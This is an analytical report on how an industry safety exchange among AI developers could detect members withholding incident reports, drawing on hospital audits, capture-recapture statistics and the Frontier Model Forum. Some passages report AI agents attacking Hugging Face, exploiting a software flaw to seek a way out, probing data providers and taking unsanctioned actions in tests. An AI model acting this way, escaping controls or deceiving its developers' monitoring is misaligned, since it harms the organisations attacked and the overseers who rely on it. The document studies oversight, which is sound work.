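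Suppose a trivial report earns credit g if nobody tests it. If the exchange tests a fraction a of all reports and recognizes every trivial one it tests, it needs a penalty of at least:

**g(1 − a)/a**

Testing one report in ten requires a penalty of nine times the credit, while testing one in four requires three times.

Honest members also bear some of this risk. If the tests wrongly condemn 5% of good reports and the exchange tests one in ten, an honest sender loses its credit and receives the penalty once in every 200 reports. This reduces the average value of an honest report by just 5%, but a single wrong penalty could drive out a member that sends only a few reports a year. The exchange should therefore let the sender answer questions and supply missing details before judging a report.

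## Estimating what members have kept back

Even a perfect scoring system covers only the reports members submit. To estimate what members have kept back, the exchange needs other evidence, such as a member's internal records, a separate list of incidents, an event the member must have seen, or the number of findings a similar firm would normally have.

### Auditing internal records

The most direct method is to search a member's raw records for incidents and check how many it reported. US health inspectors have done this with hospitals, which run internal systems for staff to report patient harm.

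The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) began with a random sample of 780 patients who left the hospital in October 2008. All were on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people. Nurses and medical coders searched their records for warning signs, such as a new diagnosis after admission or a return to the hospital within 30 days. Doctors then reviewed 420 cases and identified 302 events in which care had harmed a patient.

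The inspectors asked the hospitals which of these events their reporting systems had captured. The hospitals gave answers about 293 events, and their systems had captured 40 of them, or 14%. The systems had captured only 2 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient.

Most of these failures to report seem to have been innocent. Hospital administrators thought that staff had not recognized 62% of all the events as reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious mistake or the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported, but administrators suspected that in these cases staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would report them.

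A follow-up in 2025 covered 770 patients discharged in October 2018, among whom there were 299 harmful events. Hospitals responded about 266 of these events and had captured 94, or 35%. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that they had missed 49% and that the inspectors could not tell whether they had captured the other 16%. The inspectors call this an improvement on the first study, in which hospitals missed 86%, but the share missed in the follow-up would be 65% if hospitals had also missed the unclear cases. The follow-up also counted events that hospitals captured through other surveillance systems, which may explain part of the improvement.

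The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) examined what hospitals did with the events they had captured, which is the most relevant question for a safety exchange.

| Stage | Events |
|---|---|
| Inspectors identified harm and the hospital answered | 266 |
| The hospital had captured the event | 94 |
| Federal or state rules required an outside report | 15 |
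| The hospital made the required report | 5 |

The audit therefore separates events that a hospital overlooked from events that it captured but did not pass on. Even the ten missing reports are not clear cases of withholding. One hospital believed that a patient had arrived with an infection, but the inspectors' doctors said it had developed more than three days after admission. Other hospitals could not say whether they had reported an event, and the inspectors counted those events as unreported.

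Hospitals also voluntarily shared 7 of the 79 captured events that no rule required them to report. But this count leaves out reports to patient safety organizations, because the law keeps those reports confidential. These organizations analyze hospitals' reports and advise on improvements, and they are probably the closest thing hospitals have to a safety exchange. Hospitals may therefore have shared more than the audit could detect.

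An exchange among AI developers could use a similar procedure. An auditor would sample a member's test runs, search them for warning signs and give the suspicious ones to reviewers who had not seen the member's reports. The auditor would then compare the reviewers' findings with those reports and ask the member about any gaps.

The sample needed depends on how common incidents are. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) note in *Deviant Machines* that the UK AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. At that rate, a random sample of 100 runs would include about eight incidents. If only one run in 10,000 contained an incident, a random sample of 1,000 runs would contain none about 90% of the time. The auditor would then have to rely on searching for known warning signs, and would miss any incident that showed none of them.

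An audit also can't find what a firm never recorded or noticed. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company's first automated scan found a quarter of the secrets it later recovered by reproducing the attacker's decoding. An auditor relying on the first scan would have thought the company's records were far more complete than they were.

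### Comparing two incomplete lists

An exchange that cannot inspect internal records can compare its reports with someone else's list. Suppose outside assessors find 20 incidents among the members, the members report 30, and 12 incidents are on both lists. Members therefore reported 12 of the assessors' 20, or 60%. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the total is:

**20 × 30 / 12 = 50**

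The two lists contain 38 different incidents, so an estimated 12 are on neither.

This method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to count animals. They tag the animals they catch, release them, and then check how many animals in a second catch have tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains the formula and notes that researchers have also used the method to estimate the number of faults in software.

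The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more likely than other incidents to be on the second. Conspicuous incidents break this assumption. Suppose the assessors and the members each find 80% of 50 conspicuous incidents and 20% of 50 obscure ones. Each list then has 50 incidents, and 34 are on both (32 conspicuous and 2 obscure). The formula gives a total of 74 instead of 100, so members appear to have reported 68% of incidents when they reported only half.

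Estimating the two groups separately would give the correct answer of 50 incidents in each. But this works only if the exchange can tell which incidents are conspicuous, and the method can't correct for unrecorded differences.

An exchange can still test how much dependence would matter. The usual measure is the odds ratio, which is how many times higher the odds of a member reporting an incident are if the assessors also found it. Here the assessors alone found 8 incidents and the members alone reported 18, so the number on neither list is:

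**odds ratio × 8 × 18 / 12**

| Odds ratio | Incidents on neither list | Estimated total | Share that members reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 12 | 50 | 60% |
| 3 | 36 | 74 | 41% |
| 5 | 60 | 98 | 31% |

Boden and Ozonoff (2008), in *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, ran this kind of test on workplace injuries in six US states from 1998 to 2001. They matched records from a federal survey of employers with claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees, by details such as the worker's name, the employer and the date of injury. They counted only injuries that kept people off work for more than a few days.

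Assuming the two sources are independent, the survey captured between 51% and 76% of injuries, depending on the state, and the compensation systems captured between 65% and 93%. The survey missed almost 340,000 injuries in total, including about 69,000 that the compensation systems also missed.

Boden and Ozonoff expected the sources to overlap more than independent ones would. The same person may handle both kinds of report, and an injury that a worker never mentions to a supervisor will rarely reach either source. Assuming an odds ratio of 5 raised the estimated number of injuries missed by the survey to more than 610,000. They could not measure the true odds ratio without a third source or further assumptions, so they treated the estimate that assumed independence as the minimum number of injuries.

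The same reasoning applies more strongly to deliberate withholding, because a firm that hides a finding from its rivals will probably hide it from assessors too. In the example, members therefore probably reported no more than 60% of their findings.

Combining more sources helps to find unreported cases. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* combined four Norwegian registers and found 246 fatal work injuries, 44% more than the Labour Inspection Authority had registered. Reporting rates can also differ between groups. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* estimated that underreporting was 50% higher among workers in insecure jobs than among those in standard ones. Large and small members of an exchange might similarly differ in ways that its average hides.

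Some errors make the estimate too high instead. If the exchange's staff fail to recognize 3 of the 12 matches, the estimated total rises from 50 to 67 and the share reported falls to 45%. Sanitized reports make this mistake more likely because they omit details that would show that two reports describe the same incident. *Capture-Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, Boden's later study of California, varied several assumptions about which records matched and which cases to include. The survey's estimated share stayed between 42% and 49%. Assuming dependence between the sources changed that share much more.

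The lists must also cover the same kinds of incident. The two paid threat feeds that Bouwman and colleagues compared had few indicators in common. *TIBlender* reports that between 83% and 99.6% of the indicators its system found were absent from each public feed, and attributes this to differences in their sources. With so little overlap, the formula would imply an enormous hidden total, although the compilers may only have looked in different places. The estimate is also unstable when there are few matches. With lists of 20 and 30 incidents, two matches imply a total of 300 and one match implies 600.

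Even with independent lists and perfect matching, 12 matches out of 20 are consistent with a true reporting rate from about 36% to 81%. A small exchange can therefore use the method to get a rough estimate of the reporting rate for the whole group, but not to score each member fairly.

### Events that several members saw

An outsider can sometimes tell the exchange which members have a finding. Suppose a software supplier privately warns four developers of a flaw on 1 June and publishes the warning on 15 June. If the supplier tells the exchange whom it warned, the exchange can compare what each developer did.

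| Member | When it reported the flaw | What it sent |
|---|---|---|
| Arbor | 3 June | Full details and a temporary fix |
| Birch | 20 June | Full details |
| Cedar | Never | – |
| Dogwood | 4 June | One vague sentence |

This test can reveal late and sanitized reports as well as silence, and the exchange doesn't have to estimate when each member learned of the flaw. But Cedar may have stayed silent because it had stopped using the software, or because it had read Arbor's report and saw no reason to repeat it. The exchange could let members send a one-line confirmation, such as "we received this warning on 1 June", which would make Cedar's silence harder to excuse.

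An attack can serve the same purpose when the victim and the source both have records. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had attacked it and that it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on 20 July. After the first announcement, an exchange could have asked every member to check whether its agents were involved. A member that knew the answer would then have had to give it or lie, instead of staying quiet.

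Members will probably behave better in these tests than they usually do. As in Dye's model, a firm has less reason to withhold a finding when others are likely to know that it has one. A member that reports every shared warning may still withhold discoveries that only it has made.

The exchange could avoid this problem by planting events without telling members it was watching. It might have a researcher send selected members an invented weakness, then see which of them shared it. A member that normally shares half of what it learns would pass three of these tests in a row one time in eight, so the exchange would need several events to learn much about any one member.

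Each planted event would waste engineers' time, and a firm might change a working safeguard to fix a fault that did not exist. Planting a real weakness would be worse, since the exchange would have to keep a useful warning from the other members while the test ran. Members that discovered the deception might start treating genuine warnings as tests. If members already fear leaks and penalties, the exchange could lose more reports than it gained.

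Planted events would do less harm if members agreed in advance to a small number each year, with harmless content, a limit on the staff time they may take, and disclosure within days. Even then, the exchange should never plant a warning that looks urgent. Given these drawbacks, real events that reach several members are a better source of evidence, even though the exchange can't choose when they occur.

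### Comparing reports with expected rates

An exchange can also compare a member's reports with the number it would expect from the member's activity. The expectation has three parts:

**expected findings noticed = activity × incidents per unit of activity × chance of noticing each one**

The table covers three developers that each ran 10,000 similar tests. A near miss is an incident that could have caused harm but did not.

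| | Near misses reported | Serious incidents | Near misses per serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbor | 40 | 2 | 20 |
| Birch | 4 | 0 | – |
| Cedar | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Birch and Cedar reported the same number of near misses, but Cedar's figure is more suspicious. Birch had no serious incidents, so its systems may be safer. Cedar had as many serious incidents as Arbor, which suggests that it had more near misses than it reported.

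But Cedar may not have noticed them. The exchange could ask it to run its monitoring software on a set of recorded incidents and count how many it flags. Suppose a firm as risky as Arbor has 50 near misses in 10,000 tests. If Cedar's software catches 10% of incidents, Cedar would have noticed about five, so its four reports are nearly complete. If the software catches 80%, Cedar would have noticed about 40, and the exchange should ask why Cedar didn't report the other 36.

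The expected rate is often uncertain because models and test conditions differ. In the UK institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 took 17 unsanctioned actions in 43 runs, about seven times the rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which took two in 35. The institute had also turned on internet access and turned off some safeguards, so neither rate would apply to a developer's ordinary tests. An exchange that used one developer's rate to judge another could wrongly conclude that a developer with a safer model was withholding incidents.

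Changes in the number of reports over time are no easier to interpret. Ten of the 34 hospital administrators whom the HHS Office of Inspector General interviewed in its first study said that data from their reporting systems could be hard to interpret. For example, more reports of an event could mean that it had become more common or that staff had become better at reporting it.

Public databases of AI incidents do not provide the missing rates. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogs failures of AI agents, warns that its counts depend on who publishes. Companies with well-developed disclosure programs are more visible, and firms seldom report when a safeguard worked. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a comparison of 1,901 AI incidents with companies' financial filings, notes that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking organizations. An exchange that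 used such counts as a benchmark would expect the most from firms that already disclose the most.

An exchange should therefore be willing to give no estimate. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) sorts estimates of harm by the evidence behind them. The best come directly from an authoritative source, and the next best combine several partial sources. Where there are no usable figures, experts give a plausible range. If the top of that range is more than 100 times the bottom, or the experts cannot agree, the framework recommends giving no estimate.

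### Leaks and discoveries by outsiders

A leak can prove that a finding existed, which none of the statistical methods can do. But leaks are a poor measure of how much a firm withholds. Employees are more likely to leak dramatic findings than dull ones, and a firm with thousands of employees has more potential leakers than one with 20. A firm that withholds a lot may also have no leaks because its employees are loyal or afraid.

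Leaks also make a bad second list for capture-recapture. Employees have little reason to leak an incident their employer has already shared, so few incidents would be on both lists and the formula would greatly overestimate the hidden total.

Evidence left in public can be more systematic. Transluce, an independent research group, used records from urlquery.net to find AI agents probing public data providers for weaknesses. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, this finding moved the earliest known activity of this kind from May 2026 back to March. The records were outside the developers' control, but they covered only what the agents did on the open internet.

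A leaker may also misunderstand a finding or not know that the firm has already reported it. The exchange should therefore treat a leak as a reason to ask questions or begin an audit, and hear the firm's response before imposing a penalty. It should avoid asking for the leaker's name, because asking would make other employees less willing to come forward.

### Would members keep fewer records?

One objection to audits is that firms will stop writing down anything that might embarrass them. This would make the exchange's estimates worse and deprive firms' own engineers of records they need to learn from failures. Boden and Ozonoff suggest that employers may similarly leave injuries unrecorded because they fear that high injury rates will trigger a government inspection. Criminologists call it restrictive deterrence when a penalty changes how people offend but does not stop them from offending.

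Recording a finding that Arbor has decided not to share is worth v to its engineers, but there is a probability a that an audit will find the record and lead to a penalty P. Arbor keeps the record only if v is at least aP. If v is 10, a is 10% and P is 200, the expected penalty is 20, so Arbor writes nothing down. Raising the penalty makes the problem worse, because Arbor then records fewer of the findings it withholds.

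The exchange could respond by specifying in advance which records members must keep, and penalizing missing ones. If it notices a missing record with probability b and charges a penalty M, Arbor keeps the record when:

**v + bM ≥ aP**

When b is 30% and M is 50, the left side is 25, so Arbor does better by withholding the record, even though an auditor may find it.

Automatic records are the easiest to specify. A developer could number every test run, keep its log for two years, and record what staff decided about each alert. A gap in the numbering would then reveal a missing log. Setting a retention period also prevents accidental losses. When OpenAI rebuilt its software repository after an outage in July 2026, it erased the message board that its agents had been using there.

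Records that a firm needs for other purposes are even safer to rely on. The hospital inspectors worked from medical records, which hospitals need to treat patients. An AI developer similarly needs records of its computing costs, changes to its software and repairs to its safeguards. An auditor who found an unexplained repair could investigate whether the developer had kept back the problem that led to it.

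The rules also have to define what counts as an incident. In the first hospital study, none of the 34 hospitals whose administrators gave interviews kept a list of events that staff had to report. Staff in the study reported every patient fall, which hospitals often train them to do, but only 1 of 17 catheter-related events. The inspectors recommended a national list of reportable events in 2012. Thirteen years later, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* still called for shared definitions of harm, a recommendation the office lists as unimplemented.

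Required records cannot capture everything, because engineers can discuss what a log means by telephone and write nothing down. An exchange can reduce the temptation to keep things off the record by using most audits only to estimate how much the group as a whole is sharing. Members would then have less to fear from an honest record, and the exchange could reserve penalties for firms that destroy required records or lie to an auditor.

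## What can be seen of sharing among AI developers

The Frontier Model Forum runs the best-known safety exchange among AI developers. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All the Forum's member firms signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information it covers:

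- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses that could compromise a model's safety or security. Examples include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards, and data poisoning, which is tampering with its training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share who the attackers may be and how they operate.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

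The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine ways recipients may use the information they receive: to detect threats, monitor for misuse, find and fix their own weaknesses, strengthen safeguards, test models, train models more safely, do safety research, prepare for incidents, and write internal safety policies.

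These limits should make members more willing to share, because they bar rivals from using a safety finding to build a better product. But the limits are hard to enforce, because an engineer who learns how another company trains its filter cannot forget it when working on something else.

The Forum's descriptions of the agreement mention no minimum contribution. A member could apparently read everything, send nothing and still comply.

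### Claims without figures

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes. In May, the Forum added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but did not describe any.

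The Frontier Model Forum's May brief warns that a vague mandate can produce "low-value noise", meaning information that arrives without context, priorities or clear relevance to the recipient. It can also lead to under-sharing, which the brief attributes to nobody being clearly responsible for receiving or acting on a type of information. That explanation leaves out deliberate withholding, although the brief says elsewhere that firms may fear legal liability or losing ground to competitors.

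Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, also told a congressional subcommittee that exchanges should focus on "signal rather than volume" and prioritize information that recipients can act on (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). This is sensible advice after the experience of Automated Indicator Sharing, but it doesn't include a way to tell whether an exchange is succeeding.

None of these documents gives the number of reports, how long members took to send them, or any measure of their quality. The Future of Life Institute (2025) had already noted that it was unclear how members implemented and used the agreement. As of late June 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* listed only the original announcement and the February and May documents as updates.

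The lack of figures is not evidence of free-riding, because the exchange is confidential and has so few members that even a total could reveal too much. If only two members sent reports in a quarter, each could subtract its own from the published total and learn how many the other had sent. A large total also would not prove that sharing was working. Outsiders can conclude that members have shared something, but not how much, how promptly, or whether each member did its part.

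### Sharing against a common adversary

The most specific public account of the exchange concerns distillation, which means training one AI model on another's answers. Distillation has many legitimate uses, but developers object when a competitor does it on a large scale and in breach of their terms of service. According to Meserole, the new model can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards.

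Early in 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published information about distillation attacks they had detected, as Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three were sharing information through the Forum to detect such attacks. The report relied on people familiar with the matter and did not indicate how much the companies had shared.

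Firms have several reasons to share this kind of finding more readily than a failure of their own model.

| | Distillation attack | Failure of the firm's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Who looks bad | Mainly the attacker | The firm |
| What sharing may reveal | How the firm detects suspicious accounts | How it trains, tests or protects its models |
| How a recipient can use the report | Search its own records for similar activity | Build a test and run it on a different model |
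| Who gains if the firm stays silent | Often a competitor of every member | Possibly the firm itself |

In the repeated game described earlier, an exchange needed to catch 44% of withholding when a member lost 8 units by sharing honestly, but only 3% when the member lost 2. If members lose little by sharing distillation findings, they may exchange them freely even though the Forum has little ability to detect withholding.

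Public evidence is too selective to confirm that firms share these findings more readily. The companies had reason to publicize distillation because they wanted the US government to act against it, but they have less reason to publicize exchanges about their own mistakes. Members also say they have shared jailbreaks, which exploit weaknesses in their own models but still involve someone trying to get past the safeguards. Google's training mistake involved no attacker, so it would fit the Forum's published examples less well.

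The companies may have cooperated more on their own models after the incidents of July 2026. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said in mid-September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing safety for several weeks. Lehane gave no details of what they had shared.

Lehane also said that the companies did not need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety. Meserole had asked in June for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows, especially on distillation. Both could be right, because describing a fault to a rival is different from agreeing with that rival to refuse certain customers. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that would let companies work together on AI systems that escape human control, on biological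 and cyber threats, and on data extraction by Chinese firms. If it passed, a company could no longer plausibly cite antitrust law as its reason for sharing findings about outsiders but not about its own models.

### Two government channels

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 called for an AI-ISAC. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an infrastructure sector. In February 2026 it was still a draft memo with no launch date. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that Nick Andersen of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said officials were considering several options and wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. Meserole argued in June that strengthening existing channels would be faster than building new ones.

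A separate coordination group followed in July. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the group brings AI developers and providers of essential services together to share software vulnerabilities that AI systems have found. It includes developers of open-source models, but the White House did not name them.

The coordination group mainly deals with faults in software that banks, hospitals and energy networks use, rather than failures of the AI models themselves. Another developer would need to know both about the Artifactory flaw that OpenAI's models exploited and why the models had gone looking for a way out. The group would be a natural place to report the flaw, but not necessarily to explain the models' behavior.

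Having several reporting channels also makes it harder to judge whether a silent member is free-riding, because a firm that sends nothing to the Forum may have reported elsewhere. An exchange could ask members to note where else they have reported a finding, without requiring them to write it up twice.

### How the Hugging Face attack became public

Hugging Face was the first to publicly disclose the attack against it. OpenAI revealed its models' role five days later, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

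This makes the case weak evidence about what developers volunteer. OpenAI published an account that the law arguably did not require. But once Hugging Face had announced the attack, others could have traced it to OpenAI, so staying silent had become riskier. The case doesn't show what OpenAI would have done about a failure that left no evidence outside the company.

More encouragingly, Anthropic disclosed intrusions that two of its victims had not noticed. However, it looked for the intrusions only after OpenAI's announcement, when the public was paying close attention to such failures.

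GovAI observes that the public learned of recent incidents from AI companies, the businesses their agents had breached, independent researchers and government evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute. Several jurisdictions already had mandatory reporting rules, so GovAI concludes that these rules have important gaps.

California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. Three of the four types of incident involve actual harm, such as an injury. As Arnold and Llerena explain, the fourth has three conditions:

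1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. It did so outside a test designed to elicit that behavior.
3. The incident demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought the Hugging Face attack might meet some of these conditions but doubted that it met all. California officials later said it fell below the state's threshold. A developer may also not be able to tell whether an incident meets the conditions until someone investigates it, and reports are partly meant to enable that investigation.

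Mandatory reports might not reach other developers. OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities about the attack, but GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require developers to share lessons across the industry. Arnold and Llerena write that the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. They also warn that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

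GovAI and the Frontier Model Forum disagree about how to handle near misses. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover them, along with incidents during training, testing and internal use. The Forum thinks voluntary exchanges are generally better for less serious events. It argues that broad mandates could bury important reports and that firms will share less if taking part in an exchange exposes them to reporting duties.

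The Forum's concern is reasonable, but the July incidents make it risky to rely on voluntary sharing alone. A company may not recognize the importance of an early warning, and nobody outside the company can ask about an event that left no trace. A short mandatory notice would create a record without requiring an immediate explanation. Arnold and Llerena suggest such notices for cases where a full report would interfere with the response. They would also let companies combine and anonymize some reports. If a regulator told the exchange how many near misses its members had reported, the exchange could compare that number with its own, as long as both counted the same kinds of event.

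Even perfect sharing within the Forum would not have warned Hugging Face, because it is not a member. The Forum planned in February to begin trial exchanges with companies outside its membership, starting with other leading AI developers. Organizations that AI agents might attack would still need a separate warning.

### What an exchange can measure with six members

An exchange this small will often see patterns that mean nothing. Suppose each of six members has an average of six findings a year and honestly reports every one. If findings turn up independently, a particular member has about a 6% chance of reporting two or fewer in a year. The chance that at least one of the six does so is:

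**1 − (1 − 0.062)⁶ ≈ 32%**

In almost one year in three, an honest member would therefore look as if it were withholding most of its findings.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Suppose the exchange introduces a shorter reporting form that has no effect, and each of the six members is equally likely to send more or fewer reports the following year. At least five members would send more about 11% of the time. All six would do so 1.6% of the time, so an increase by every member would be better evidence that the form worked. But one new kind of attack could also give all six more to report.

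Comparisons between groups have the same problem. If the three largest of six members all send more reports than the three smallest, this could be a coincidence. There are 20 ways to choose three members out of six, so the three largest would have a 5% chance of being the top three reporters even if size made no difference.

Collecting data for longer would usually help, but AI models change quickly. After five years, the exchange might have 30 reports from each member, many of them about models that nobody uses any more. A fall in jailbreak reports could mean less sharing, better safeguards or a switch to a different kind of model. Capture-recapture would also be hard to use, because six firms may produce very few matching reports.

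Matching findings is also harder because many are written explanations. Software can recognize two copies of a malicious file, but two developers may describe the same training fault in different terms. Detailed reports may also expose trade secrets, since explaining why a model failed can reveal how the company built it.

One advantage of a small exchange is that its staff can examine every report. With six members each sending six reports a year, it would receive 36. If an engineer needed two days to check each one carefully, the full set would take 72 working days. Staff would not need to estimate quality from a sample, and they could question the sender while the people involved still remembered the finding.

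Measures of individual reports would still work, such as whether another engineer can reproduce the fault, how long the firm took to report it after understanding it, which details it removed, and what recipients changed as a result.

Events that affect every member are also useful. After OpenAI's announcement on July 21, the Forum could have asked the other five members whether they had searched their own test records, when they had begun and what they had found. Their answers would have covered the entire membership, so the Forum could have interpreted them without statistics. Anthropic has already answered these questions in its public account.

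The Forum could publish a few yearly totals, such as the number of faults that at least two members confirmed and the number of reports that led to a repair. It could withhold any figure that came from only one or two members.

### Could embedded assessors find what members withhold?

Independent assessors have recently begun working inside two of the Forum's members. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments by four organizations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December. Mowshowitz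 (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the plans for METR and Goodfire.

| Assessor | Stated task | Records or tools |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Assess whether models might covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, test results and flagged behavior |
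| METR at OpenAI | Look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Help monitor and debug training | Tools for analyzing the inner workings of models |

None of these stated tasks is to compare what a company knows with what it shares with rivals. An assessor could make that comparison only if the company agreed to extend the assessor's work.

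METR has already made a similar comparison with a public document. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on both the public and private versions of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one difference between them. According to the public version, AI was speeding up Anthropic's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Privately, the company estimated a factor just below two and considered a higher one plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may have been accurate, but only someone who had read the private version could tell how close the estimate was to the threshold.

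To check a company's contributions to an exchange, an assessor would need a list of the company's internal findings and a copy of what it had sent. METR's broad access at Anthropic would best suit this check. At OpenAI, METR's first assessment covers a single training run, and Transluce must ask OpenAI for any additional access. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's arrangements fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised, and Transluce does not consider its access comparable.

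Suppose an assessor at Arbor finds 20 problems that belong in the exchange. Arbor's staff had recognized 14 of them and reported nine. Arbor shared 45% of its problems but 64% of those it knew about. The assessor could ask about the five known problems that Arbor did not report, and treat the six it missed as a monitoring problem. Hospital inspectors similarly separated harm that staff had not noticed from harm they had noticed but not reported.

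The companies' redaction rights might limit what the assessor could publish. Anthropic cannot block publication of METR's work inside the company, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data and details of model designs, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may say whether it considers a redaction justified.

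METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was subject to broader redaction terms, which let Anthropic remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR responded with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Research speed is especially sensitive commercially, so a report on a failed safeguard might need fewer cuts.

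OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because one of the models behind the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. But Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee could see a comparison that the public could not.

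Stating that Arbor had reported nine of its 14 known findings would reveal no technical details. The company might still consider the numbers confidential, so the original agreement should include the right to publish them.

METR works with two members, Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle check both sides of an exchange. For example, it could see whether a fault that Anthropic understood in March reached OpenAI in a usable form. But both companies would have to trust METR not to pass other secrets between them, and if METR used a separate team for each company, those teams might be unable to compare notes.

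The assessors would also see only the companies that let them in. Six AI companies have signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, so more companies may eventually allow such access. Until then, an exchange that used assessors would know most about the members that had agreed to the closest inspection. It should not take the gaps assessors find at those members as evidence that they share less than the rest.
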